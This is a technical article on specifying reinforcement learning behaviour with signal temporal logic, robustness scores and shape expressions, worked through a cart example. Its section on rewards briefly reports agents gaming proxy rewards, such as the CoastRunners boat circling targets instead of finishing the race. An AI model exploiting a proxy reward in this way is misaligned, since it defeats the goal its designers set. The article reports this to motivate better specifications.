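# Specifying the behaviour of reinforcement learning policies with temporal logic and trajectory shapes

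## Policies, trajectories and the need for a specification

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions, receiving a number in return, and gradually shifting towards the actions that bring higher numbers. The method has produced programs that beat the best human players of Go. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also lists data centres and the plasma inside fusion reactors among the things that reinforcement learning programs have learned to control.

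A controller that moves something physical needs a clear specification of what it should do. Engineers use the specification to train the controller and later to test it, and an attacker can try to make the controller violate it. The specification is usually a numerical reward, but it can instead be written in one of two families of formal language. Temporal logics specify what must happen and when, and shape expressions describe a movement as a sequence of segments, such as a rise, a level stretch and a fall.

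### How reinforcement learning works

A controller pushes a cart along a straight track. At each time step, it observes the cart's state (position and velocity) and picks an action (a push to the left or right). The policy is the rule that turns what the controller observes into an action. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. After each push, the cart moves to a new state and the controller receives a reward, written R(s, a) because it depends on the state s and the action a.

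Training does not chase the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of all the rewards in a run, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the quicker route has a slightly higher return. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The best policy has the highest expected return, which is an average over possible outcomes because the same push may not always have the same effect.

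The standard mathematical model of the problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the cart got there.

Each run of a policy produces a trajectory. Textbooks include the actions and rewards in it, but the values of the system's variables over time are usually enough to judge behaviour. For the cart, that is mostly a list of positions. A policy can produce many different trajectories, since the starting point may vary and the track may be slippery. The distinction between policy and trajectory matters because engineers train and deploy a policy, but most of what people want from it concerns the trajectories.

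### Reward as a statement of intent

Someone has to write the reward function. If it rewards only success, a learner that begins with random actions may never succeed, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore reward things that usually accompany success. The reward is then a proxy for the goal, and training favours behaviour that increases the reward even when it doesn't serve the goal.

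The best-known case is a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on the game's score, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. The game also awards points for hitting targets along the course. As Dharna and colleagues retell it, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without needing to finish the race.

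The learning worked in that case, because the policy was good at what the reward favoured. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool, makes the same point in a world small enough to solve exactly. It sets a reward of +20 for falling into a pit, and the computed optimal policy heads for the nearest pit. The learning algorithm found that policy in all 10 runs. *Q-Learning Lab* also describes a setting in which the agent behaved in what looked like the same way, although the written reward did not make the pit the best choice. It reports that this behaviour was first mistaken for the result of a faulty reward. Watching the agent was not enough to distinguish the two cases, so its behaviour had to be compared with the computed optimum.

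Extra rewards for intermediate progress often cause trouble. Murphy mentions a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and may learn to touch it over and over. A classic result is that extra rewards don't change the best policy if the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function that rates states. The agent then loses by moving back what it gained by moving to a better-rated state. But the best policy will still be wrong if the original reward described the goal poorly.

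A deeper difficulty is that a return is a quantity to maximise, with no threshold between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, noted that a policy which maximises a hand-written reward need not satisfy the designer's requirements, and that it is hard to prove that more reward means satisfying them better. In CoastRunners, for example, a score 20 percent above the human average does not show whether the boat finished. The requirement "the boat eventually crosses the finish line" is false of a run spent in the lagoon, however many points the run collected.

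Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, compare the two styles on a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must get out of a valley. The usual reward gives 100 for reaching the top of the right-hand hill and subtracts a tenth of the squared action for every step before that. Their requirement is that at some time the car's position exceeds 0.4, the coordinate of the hilltop. The reward includes a penalty for effort and a trade-off between effort and success, and someone had to choose both. The requirement specifies only the goal, so a designer who cares about effort has to add that separately.

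### The Markov assumption and the need for memory

R(s, a) is a Markovian reward because it depends only on the current state and action. Many ordinary requirements do not fit that form. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from driving: slowing down for 3 seconds so that a pedestrian can cross, or keeping off an unsafe road for at least 10 seconds.

Suppose the cart has to return to the centre within three steps of leaving it, and let the centre be any position within 1 of zero. Compare two runs:

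- 0, 2, 2, 0
- 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0

Only the short run satisfies the rule. Yet just before the final move, the cart is in the same state in both runs, at rest at position 2, and the same push brings it home. A Markovian reward must therefore assign the same value to that push in both runs, because the cart's position and velocity don't show how long it has been away.

A small penalty for every step outside the centre would encourage the cart to return quickly, but it is not equivalent to the rule. Ignoring the discount, a trajectory with three excursions of two steps each satisfies the rule but receives six penalties, while one with a single five-step excursion breaks the rule and receives five.

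The policy, like the reward, can need memory. Suppose the cart starts at rest at 0, must travel past 3, and must then return to 0 and stay there. The right action at rest at 0 is to go at the start but to remain at the end. A policy that depends only on position and velocity chooses its action the same way both times, so it cannot carry out the task reliably. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, state more generally that when the objective is a formal specification, the best policy usually depends on the history, and the reward is a function of the whole trajectory that does not split into separate rewards for each state and action.

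Murphy observes that the Markov assumption does not limit generality, because one can always enlarge the state to include the entire past. But a state that grows with every step soon becomes too large to learn from, and most of what it stores is useless. The three-step rule needs only one extra number, a count of the steps since the cart left the centre. With that count included, the two runs above are in different states before the final push, so a Markovian reward can differ between them.

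How much memory a task needs depends on its requirements. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) uses a test task similar to the cart's. A position must go above 3 and afterwards below −3, return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of visiting either region, and stay between −6 and 6 throughout. Four remembered modes are enough to track the order of the visits and the outer limits: nothing reached yet, first region reached, both reached, and limit broken. The 30-step deadline also requires a clock. Reward machines, which are automata that track progress by reading events during a run, provide this kind of compact memory.

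Some tasks cannot be expressed with a Markovian reward even when the state is fully observable. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) treated a task as a set of acceptable policies and proved that, for some tasks, no Markovian reward makes exactly those policies optimal. One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's coordinates. A smaller example has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one of the states. Two policies do this. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the two unwanted policies, which use the same action in both states, are optimal too.

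That result is narrower than it may sound. A designer who needs only one acceptable policy can reward moving left and ignore the other directions. Abel and colleagues found inexpressible tasks in nearly every setting they sampled, but those tasks were random sets of policies, which few people want, in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions. They also gave an efficient method that, for a finite environment, constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) later derived exact conditions for three practically interesting classes of task, including those with several objectives and those in which risk matters. For timed requirements on a robot or a vehicle, the missing clock is probably the more common obstacle.

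Abel and colleagues also separate the question of what the task is from the question of which signal will get a learner to do it. They propose treating reward as an answer to the second question only. A different kind of statement could then specify the task.

### Three ways to state what is wanted

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour as a sequence of states. Under this definition, a specification is a formal statement of intent that separates the acceptable sequences from the rest. There are three main ways to write one for a moving system.

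The most direct way to specify a behaviour is to supply a trajectory for the policy to reproduce. This reference trajectory may come from a recording of a skilled operator or from a planning program, and the policy's error is its distance from the reference at each moment. This method needs no special language and works well when every detail matters. However, a recording fixes every detail, including those nobody cared about. If the operator happened to pause before setting off, the policy must pause too. Timing is also a common difficulty for objectives that add up a cost at each step. *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems* (2024) notes that such an objective cannot easily express the task of visiting several locations unless the designer already knows the best time to be at each one.

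A formula states only the conditions that matter. Signal temporal logic, the main language of this kind, builds requirements from inequalities such as "position is above 3" and operators such as "always" and "eventually within an interval". Any trajectory that meets the conditions is acceptable, even if it does something the author forgot to rule out. The logic also gives each trajectory a robustness score, which measures by how much it meets or violates the conditions.

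The remaining option is to describe the form of the movement, as people often do when they talk of a quick rise, a short hold and a gentle return. *Mining Shape Expressions with ShapeIt* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) uses linear shape expressions, which are like the patterns used to search text, but with straight line segments in place of letters. Constraints on the segments' parameters set how steep or how long each may be. Such a pattern can require a single rise followed by a single fall without fixing the starting time.

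### Four runs of a cart

We compare these approaches using one small example. Somebody tells the cart's controller in words to go past 3 early, come back near 0, never exceed 5, and do it in one smooth out-and-back move. Four runs produce these positions at times 0 to 11.

| t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
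| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Trace A is what the speaker had in mind, with the cart climbing past 3 at t = 3, holding for a step, and returning to 0 by t = 7. Trace B is the same movement two steps later, and the speaker would be equally satisfied with it because t = 5 still counts as early.

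In trace C the cart goes past 3 almost at once, comes back to 0 and never gets near 5. But it makes the trip three times, covering the whole distance in a single step each way, so the motion is not one smooth move. Trace D has the right form and timing, and would be hard to tell from A on a plot, but its plateau is at 2.9, so the cart never passes 3 and the run fails.

The words "early", "near" and "smooth" have no exact meaning yet, so anyone who turns the instruction into a specification has to choose one for each. Whatever the choices, the specification should accept A and B and reject C and D.

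## Signal temporal logic: writing a requirement and scoring a trajectory

The instruction to the cart combines thresholds on position with limits on time. Signal temporal logic (STL) expresses both in one formula that a computer can check against a recorded run. Most of its operators come from an older logic that could not express numerical thresholds or time limits.

### From the order of events to timed inequalities

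In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic as a language for specifying how programs should behave while they run. He received the Turing Award for the idea in 1996 (Maler, *Amir Pnueli and the Dawn of Hybrid Systems*, 2010). Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a run as a sequence of steps, and each basic statement is either true or false at each step. "Always p" (G p, for "globally") requires p at every step from now on, "eventually p" (F p, for "finally") requires it at some step, and "p until q" (p U q) requires p to hold up to a step at which q holds.

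Let *far* and *home* be two such statements about the cart. The formula F(*far* and F *home*) requires the cart to get far away at some point and to be home at some later point. It fixes the order but doesn't limit how many steps the return takes. LTL also has a "next" operator, which can be nested to count steps, but the count gives a duration only if every step lasts equally long.

Metric temporal logic (MTL), which Koymans published in 1990, attaches a time interval to each operator. F[0,6] *far* requires the cart to be far away at some time between 0 and 6. But *far* is still only a label, which someone has to attach to the data by other means.

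Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković closed that gap in 2004 with STL, which replaces the labels with inequalities over real-valued signals, so that *far* becomes x ≥ 3. They wanted to check simulations of analog circuits, where a voltage must settle into a given band within a given number of nanoseconds. Their later overview, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, reports industrial trials on a flash memory and a memory interface.

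*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) describes this history as the gradual removal of three features of LTL. MTL dropped the idea that time is only an ordering, and STL dropped discrete states. The third feature, the yes-or-no answer, suits real-valued signals poorly because, if the limit is x ≤ 5, a run that reaches 5.001 and a run that reaches 500 both get "no". The robustness score, which Donzé and Maler helped to develop, replaces that answer with a number.

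### The grammar and its yes-or-no meaning

Four rules generate every STL formula:

φ ::= f(x) ≥ 0 | not φ | φ and ψ | φ U[a,b] ψ

Here f is any function of the signal's current values. The inequality x ≥ 3 fits the pattern as x − 3 ≥ 0, and |x| ≤ 1 fits it as 1 − |x| ≥ 0. Logicians call such an inequality a predicate. The remaining operators are abbreviations:

- φ or ψ means not (not φ and not ψ)
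- φ → ψ ("if φ then ψ") means (not φ) or ψ
- F[a,b] φ means true U[a,b] φ
- G[a,b] φ means not F[a,b] (not φ)

A formula is true or false at a particular time t, and its intervals count from t. "Not" and "and" have their ordinary meanings, and the timed operators work as follows:

- G[a,b] φ holds at t if φ holds at every time from t+a to t+b.
- F[a,b] φ holds at t if φ holds at some time from t+a to t+b.
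- φ U[a,b] ψ holds at t if ψ holds at some time t′ from t+a to t+b, and φ holds at every time from t to t′.

A signal satisfies a formula if the formula holds at time 0. Because the intervals are relative, they add up when operators are nested, so evaluating F[0,6] G[0,3] (x ≥ 3) requires a run that lasts at least until time 9.

Definitions of "until" differ on whether φ must still hold at the moment t′ when ψ holds. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) and *STL-SVPIO* (Zheng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) include that moment, as does the definition above, but Maler and Ničković leave it out. The choice can change whether a run satisfies a formula. For example, someone might write (x < 3) U[0,6] (x ≥ 3) to mean that the cart stays below 3 until it gets there. If x < 3 must still hold when x ≥ 3 becomes true, no run can satisfy the formula. Without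 that condition, run A satisfies it at t = 3. Donzé and Maler include the moment in their yes-or-no definition but exclude it from their score, so run A fails the formula under the definition yet gets a positive score. Anyone who uses "until" with two complementary conditions should check which convention their software follows.

STL was designed for continuous time, but the cart's controller records one position per step, so checking the samples leaves the times between them unchecked. Donzé and Maler connect the samples with straight lines. These lines never go above the cart's highest recorded position or below its lowest, though a real cart might do so briefly between two samples.

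### Standard patterns

Most practical requirements combine a few patterns.

**Safety** means that something bad never happens, as in G[0,11](x ≤ 5). The same operator with a late window expresses settling. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, trained a policy to control the throttle of a simulated F-16 and required the relative error in airspeed to stay within 5 percent during the last 10 seconds of a 60-second run:

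G[50,60]( |V − V₀| / V₀ ≤ 0.05 )

where V is the airspeed and V₀ the commanded speed. The aircraft may do what it likes for the first 50 seconds, as far as this formula is concerned.

**Reaching a goal by a deadline** is written with "eventually", as in F[0,6](x ≥ 3). Nesting this operator puts goals in order. The formula F[0,6]( x ≥ 3 and F[1,5](|x| ≤ 1) ) requires the cart to reach 3 by time 6 and to be near 0 at some point between one and five steps after that. The return window is measured from when the cart reaches 3, so a cart that gets there later also has a later deadline for returning.

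"Until" handles orderings in which one thing must wait for another. Damera and colleagues plan the motion of two robot arms that pass through a shared zone divided into small cells, and only one arm may occupy a cell at a time. For each scheduled visit they write

(other arm outside the cell) U[0,W−1] (visiting arm outside the cell)

where W is a number of time samples, evaluated from the start of the visit. The formula keeps the other arm out until the visitor has left, and it also requires the visitor to leave within the window. An "always" formula that forbade both arms from being in the cell together would prevent the collision, but it would let the visitor stay forever.

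**Response within a deadline** has the form "whenever this happens, that must follow in time". The rule that the cart must return to the centre within three steps of leaving it becomes

G( |x| > 1 → F[0,3](|x| ≤ 1) )

with G lacking an interval because the rule applies throughout the run. Maler and Ničković give a fuller example from circuit design. After a trigger signal rises, |x| must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300, and it must never reach 6 at all:

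G( |x| < 6 and (trigger rises → F[0,600] G[0,300](|x| < 1)) )

The order of F and G matters. F[0,600] G[0,300] requires one unbroken calm stretch of 300 units, starting within the first 600. G[0,300] F[0,600] requires only that, at every point in the first 300 units, a calm moment follows within 600, so an oscillating signal could satisfy it. An "if … then" formula also holds when the trigger never rises, so a run in which nothing happens passes the response part.

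### The robustness score

In 2009 Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proposed to measure how far a signal lies from the boundary between satisfying and violating a formula. Computing that distance directly is hard, so in practice people compute a number by recursion on the formula. In the version of Donzé and Maler, with ρ(φ, t) for the score of φ at time t, the rules are:

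- ρ(f(x) ≥ 0, t) = f(x(t))
- ρ(not φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- ρ(φ and ψ, t) = min( ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t) )
- ρ(φ or ψ, t) = max( ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t) )
- ρ(G[a,b] φ, t) = the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ from t+a to t+b
- ρ(F[a,b] φ, t) = the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ from t+a to t+b
- ρ(φ U[a,b] ψ, t) = the maximum, over t′ from t+a to t+b, of min( ρ(ψ, t′), the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) over t″ from t to t′ )

"Always" is thus an "and" over time, and "eventually" is an "or". The rule for "until" takes the lowest score for each possible handover time t′, then keeps the highest of these. The score of a whole run is ρ(φ, 0). To compute it, a program first turns each predicate into a signal of margins, then combines these signals operator by operator, starting with the innermost. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the size of the formula.

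Two recent papers misprint these rules. Bozkurt and colleagues print max instead of min in the score for "and", although their yes-or-no definition of "and" is correct. A program that used max would pass a run even if it met only one of several requirements. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) swaps φ and ψ in the score for "until".

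A signal satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if its score is negative. This can be proved by starting with the smallest subformulas and working up to the whole formula.

1. For a predicate, f(x) > 0 makes f(x) ≥ 0 true and f(x) < 0 makes it false.
2. "Not" reverses both the sign and the truth value.
3. For "and", a positive minimum means that both scores are positive, so both parts hold. A negative minimum means that at least one score is negative, so that part fails and the conjunction fails with it.
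4. For "or", the same argument applies with max in place of min and the roles of true and false exchanged.
5. "Always", "eventually" and "until" consist of minima and maxima over times, so steps 3 and 4 cover them as well.

A score of exactly 0 does not show whether a trajectory satisfies a formula. At x = 3, the formulas "x ≥ 3" and "not (x ≥ 3)" both score 0, but only the first is true. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) therefore treats 0 as inconclusive, while other papers count it as satisfied. The difference rarely matters with real measurements, because a run that meets a limit exactly has no safety margin either way.

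### Scoring the four runs

One way to write the cart's instruction is

φ = F[0,6](x ≥ 3) and F[7,11](|x| ≤ 1) and G[0,11](x ≤ 5)

In this formula, "early" means "by time 6", "come back near 0" means "be within 1 of zero at some time from 7 to 11", and "never exceed 5" has its literal meaning. In run A, the highest position up to time 6 is 3.5, so the first margin is 3.5 − 3 = 0.5. The cart is at 0 from time 7 onwards, so the second margin is 1 − 0 = 1. Its highest position overall is 3.5, so the third margin is 5 − 3.5 = 1.5. The score is the smallest of the three margins, 0.5.

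| Run | Reach 3 by time 6 | Near 0 between 7 and 11 | Never above 5 | Score of φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| D | −0.1 | 1 | 2.1 | −0.1 |

The formula correctly accepts B and rejects D, and the score also shows that D narrowly fails. A cart that never moved would score −3, but a yes-or-no check would give it the same result as D.

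Run C should fail, but it gets the same score as run A on every requirement. The formula φ leaves out the words "in one smooth out-and-back move", so three violent round trips score the same as one gentle one.

A speed limit would exclude C. STL predicates look at one moment at a time, a limitation that Donzé and Maler point out, so one first adds the change in position as a second signal, v(t) = x(t+1) − x(t). The extra requirement is then

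G[0,10](|v| ≤ 2)

The largest step in runs A and B is 1.5, so they pass with a margin of 0.5 and keep their overall scores. Run C moves 3.5 in a single step, so its overall score drops to −1.5.

That leaves slower repetition. The run 0, 1.8, 3.5, 1.8, 0, 1.8, 3.5, 1.8, 0, 0, 0, 0 respects the speed limit and still makes the trip twice. To forbid a second trip, one can write

not F( x ≥ 3 and F( x ≤ 1 and F(x ≥ 3) ) )

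where each F without an interval reaches to the end of the run. The part after "not" describes a cart that goes out, comes back and goes out again. Run A scores 1 on this requirement, while C and the slower double trip score −0.5.

The requirement to return has a similar gap. F[7,11](|x| ≤ 1) requires the cart to be near 0 at only one moment, so a cart that passes through at time 7 and drives off to 4 would satisfy it. If the cart has to stay near 0, G[9,11](|x| ≤ 1) is the better choice, and A and B both satisfy it too. Each of these repairs is simple once somebody has seen the run that makes it necessary. But each unwanted run that somebody thinks of adds another requirement, and none of these requirements directly describes a smooth rise and fall.

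### The margin property

If a run has a positive score, every run that differs from it by less than that score at every time step also satisfies φ. Run A scores 0.5, so if the cart's position sensor is always off by less than 0.5, a measured run identical to A proves that the true run satisfied φ.

The proof rests on one inequality, which *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) uses to the same end:

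|min(a₁, a₂) − min(b₁, b₂)| ≤ max(|a₁ − b₁|, |a₂ − b₂|)

If two numbers each change by at most δ, their minimum and maximum also change by at most δ. Suppose a second run differs from A by at most δ at every step. The margins x − 3, 1 − |x| and 5 − x then each differ by at most δ. The rest of the calculation uses only minimums, maximums and changes of sign, none of which can enlarge the difference. The final score therefore differs by at most δ, and stays positive if δ is below 0.5.

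The argument holds only if the predicates change no faster than the signal. The inequality 10x − 30 ≥ 0 is equivalent to x ≥ 3, but it would give run A a margin of 5, even though a run 4 units away from A could fail. With two variables, a predicate such as x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 2 changes by up to 3δ when each variable moves by δ. Dividing the predicate by 3 corrects this. Donzé and Maler avoid the problem by stating their theorem for the values of the predicate functions instead of the original signals.

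Scaling also affects which requirement determines the score. Once φ includes the speed limit, the minimum compares a distance with a speed, and changing the unit of either can change which one is smaller. The score's sign stays the same, but comparisons between positive scores depend on the units.

Run D is 0.6 away from A at times 3 and 4, just outside the guaranteed band, and it fails. B is as much as 3 units away from A at time 6 and passes easily, although a test of distance to a reference trajectory would count that as a large error. The margin property guarantees only that runs within the band are acceptable, so runs outside it may pass or fail.

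For run A, no larger guarantee is possible, because lowering the two samples at 3.5 to just under 3 violates the formula. In general, the score may be smaller than the true distance to a violation. For example, at x = 3.5 the formula "x ≥ 3 or x ≤ 4" scores 0.5, even though no value of x violates it.

### What the minimum and maximum hide

When a formula is scored with min and max, its score comes from a single predicate at a single moment, and the rest of the run can change, within limits, without affecting it. Suppose a run fails two requirements, with scores of −1 and −3. The total is the minimum, so changing the policy to fix only the milder failure leaves it at −3. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) call this shadowing in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*. It matters most when the score is used as a reward, because the learner gets no reward for this kind of partial progress.

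According to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, the min/max score is still the most common one for testing and monitoring. Other scores reflect more of the run or are easier to optimise.

**Averaged scores.** Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, replace the minimum in "and" by a mean. When all m parts have positive scores η₁ to ηₘ, the combined score is

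( (1 + η₁)(1 + η₂) … (1 + ηₘ) )^(1/m) − 1

When any part fails, the combined score is the sum of the negative scores divided by m, so a success elsewhere cannot cancel a failure. Varnai and Dimarogonas give the example of two sets of margins, {1, 1, 1} and {1, 10, 10}. Both have a minimum of 1, but the formula above gives 1 for the first and about 5.2 for the second. Mehdipour and colleagues scale their signals to lie between −1 and 1, so margins of 10 would not occur in their work. They prove that the sign of the averaged score still shows whether the requirement is satisfied. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) extends the idea to continuous time, using integrals instead of sums.

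Averaging over time rewards a run for satisfying a requirement often. This is useful for "keep well away from the wall", but it can rank the cart's runs wrongly. For a satisfied "eventually", the averaged score is the sum of the positive margins divided by the number of samples in the window. Run A is past 3 at two of the seven samples up to time 6, and run C at three of them. Ignoring the rescaling, A gets 1/7 ≈ 0.14 for reaching 3 and C gets 1.5/7 ≈ 0.21, so C scores higher even though it ought to fail.

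Averaging scores over many runs of a policy loses the guarantee that the sign gives for a single run. Beirami and Islam compared two safety filters for their F-16 policy under strong disturbances, with 20 runs each. The mean score was 0.017 for both, but one filter satisfied the requirement in 75 percent of runs and the other in 95 percent. A few runs with large margins can offset several failures in the mean, which is a good reason to report the satisfaction rate as well.

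**Smooth scores.** Many optimisers improve a trajectory by following the gradient of the score. *GradSTL* (2025) notes that min and max are not differentiable everywhere, and where they do have a gradient, it usually points to one moment only. One can avoid gradients by encoding the formula for an integer-programming solver, but Mehdipour and colleagues point out that each "eventually" then needs a yes-or-no variable for every time step in its window, and that such encodings scale badly. The usual remedy is a smooth approximation:

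max(a₁, …, aₘ) ≈ (1/β) ln( e^(βa₁) + … + e^(βaₘ) )

with a matching formula for min. The larger β is, the closer the approximation. But it always overestimates the maximum, by up to (ln m)/β, and this can turn a failure into an apparent success. With β = 5, run D scores +0.04 on φ, although it violates the formula. With β = 10 it scores −0.03, which at least has the right sign, and the exact score is −0.1.

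Subtracting (ln m)/β ensures that the approximation never exceeds the exact score. A positive score then guarantees satisfaction, but a satisfying run may score below zero. With β = 5, run A's margin for reaching 3 falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and with β = 2 it falls to −0.10. "Not" reverses the score's sign, which would turn an underestimate into an overestimate. Before smoothing, Damera and colleagues therefore rewrite the formula so that "not" applies only to predicates.

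Damera and colleagues use a newer smooth score, called sparsemax, which also never exceeds the exact one. It gives zero weight to moments that aren't close to the extreme, which saves computation. For run A and the requirement to reach 3, with the smoothing parameter at 0.5, times 3 and 4 get half the weight each and the other five samples get none. When the planner for the two robot arms looked 200 time steps ahead and started from its previous plan, it replanned in 0.22 seconds, against 4.13 seconds for a planner with the cautious logarithmic score. The zero weights account for only part of that gain, speeding up planning by a factor of roughly 4 to 7 across their tests. In simulation, after one arm had been delayed, all 33 "until" requirements were satisfied according to the exact score, with a smallest margin of 0.28. A motion that ignored the delay scored −0.41.

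Another approach also keeps the score exact but changes the optimisation problem. To make a minimum positive, Han, Verhagen and Tumova (2025), in *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, require each of its terms to be positive. For a maximum, they require a weighted average of the terms to be positive and let the optimiser choose the weights. This introduces no approximation error, but the number of variables grows with the formula.

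Some compromise of this sort is unavoidable. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no rule for "and" can have all three of these properties:

- its sign decides satisfaction
- two equal scores combine to that same score
- it is smooth everywhere

Let A(a, b) be such a rule. If a = 0 and b is positive, a tiny change in a switches the conjunction between true and false, so A(0, b) must be 0 for every positive b. The slope of A with respect to b is therefore 0 at (0, 0), and by the same reasoning so is its slope with respect to a. Since A is smooth, A(ε, ε) must then be negligible compared with ε when ε is small. But two scores of ε should combine to ε, which is a contradiction. The plain minimum is not smooth where two parts tie, and the averaged score is not smooth where the formula switches between true and false. The sign of the logarithmic score no longer determines whether the formula is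 satisfied. Varnai and Dimarogonas designed a rule that is smooth wherever one part is clearly the smallest. Margins far above the smallest barely raise its score. With its parameter at 1, the margins {1, 10, 10} combine to about 1.002.

**Cumulative scores** add up margins over time instead of picking one or averaging them. *Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks* (2026) lists them among the scores that are smooth by construction. Varnai and Dimarogonas warn that the sign of the cumulative scores they surveyed does not reliably indicate whether a trajectory satisfies the requirement, so it is advisable to check satisfaction separately.

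**Scores for timing.** The scores so far all measure how far the values could move, but not how far the events could move in time. Runs A and B both score 0.5, but A could start three steps later and still satisfy φ, while B could start only one step later. If B started two steps later, it would pass 3 at time 7, after the deadline. Donzé and Maler give a similar example, where a signal that almost misses its deadline scores the same as one that is positive for most of the window.

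Donzé and Maler therefore define a second score, time robustness. For a predicate at a given moment, it measures how long the predicate has already been true, or how long it will remain true, with a minus sign if the predicate is false. The usual minima and maxima then combine these durations. If the result is s, shifting events by less than s in the corresponding direction does not change the verdict. Like the margin in space, this score is cautious. For reaching 3, it gives both A and B a value of 1, because each had been past 3 for one step at its best moment, so it misses A's extra room before the deadline. Donzé and Maler also combine the two kinds of score by measuring how long a signal stays at least a given amount above its threshold. They did not use time robustness to design controllers, but *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) did, and it analysed the properties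 of such scores in more detail.

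## Shape expressions: describing the form of a trajectory

STL could exclude run C only with extra requirements that each rule out one kind of unwanted run. A shape expression describes the form of a movement directly, as a sequence of curve segments.

Dejan Ničković, who had helped to invent STL in 2004, introduced the language with Qin and colleagues in *Shape Expressions for Specifying and Extracting Signal Features* (2019). They wanted to find patterns such as a voltage spike or an abnormal heartbeat in long recordings. A policy's trajectory is a recording of the same kind, so a shape expression can also serve as a specification for it.

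### Segments, operators and constraints

The linear shape expressions of Bartocci and colleagues use only straight lines. The full language starts with three kinds of segment:

- lin(a, b) is the line a·t + b
- exp(a, b, c) is the exponential curve a + b·e^(ct)
- sin(a, b, c, d) is the wave a + b·sin(ct + d)

Here t is measured from the start of the segment, and each segment also has a duration l. The letters in brackets are parameters. Someone writing an expression can fix them, limit them or leave them open, and can also add other kinds of curve.

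Four operations build larger expressions:

- φ · ψ means φ followed by ψ
- φ ∪ ψ means either φ or ψ
- φ∗ means φ repeated any number of times, including none
- φ : γ means φ with parameters that satisfy the constraint γ, a combination of inequalities

The standard example is a pulse, in which a signal leaves its usual level, stays at a lower one for a while and comes back:

lin(0, b) · lin(a₂, b₂) : a₂ < 0 · lin(0, b₃) · lin(a₄, b₄) : a₄ > 0 · lin(0, b)

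The expression doesn't fix the depth of the pulse, its steepness or its length. However, a parameter has the same value wherever it appears, and b appears twice, so the signal must return to the level it left. For the same reason, repeating the pulse with ∗ describes a train of identical pulses.

The grammar has no "and" or "not", so an expression can't require two shapes to hold at the same time or forbid a shape from appearing anywhere. But an expression that has to cover a whole run does exclude extra movements, because they don't fit into any of its segments.

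### Noise tolerance

Measured data almost never lie exactly on a line. The language therefore compares the n samples y₁ to yₙ of a segment with the values f₁ to fₙ of the ideal curve, using the mean squared error:

( (y₁ − f₁)² + … + (yₙ − fₙ)² ) / n

A signal matches an expression at noise tolerance ν if we can cut it into segments and choose parameters that satisfy the constraints, such that every segment has an error of at most ν. The set of matching signals, each paired with its parameter values, is the expression's noisy language. When ν = 0, every segment must fit its curve exactly.

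Ničković and colleagues work this out for one noisy pulse:

| Samples | Ideal segment | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 11 | level at 9 | 0.04 |
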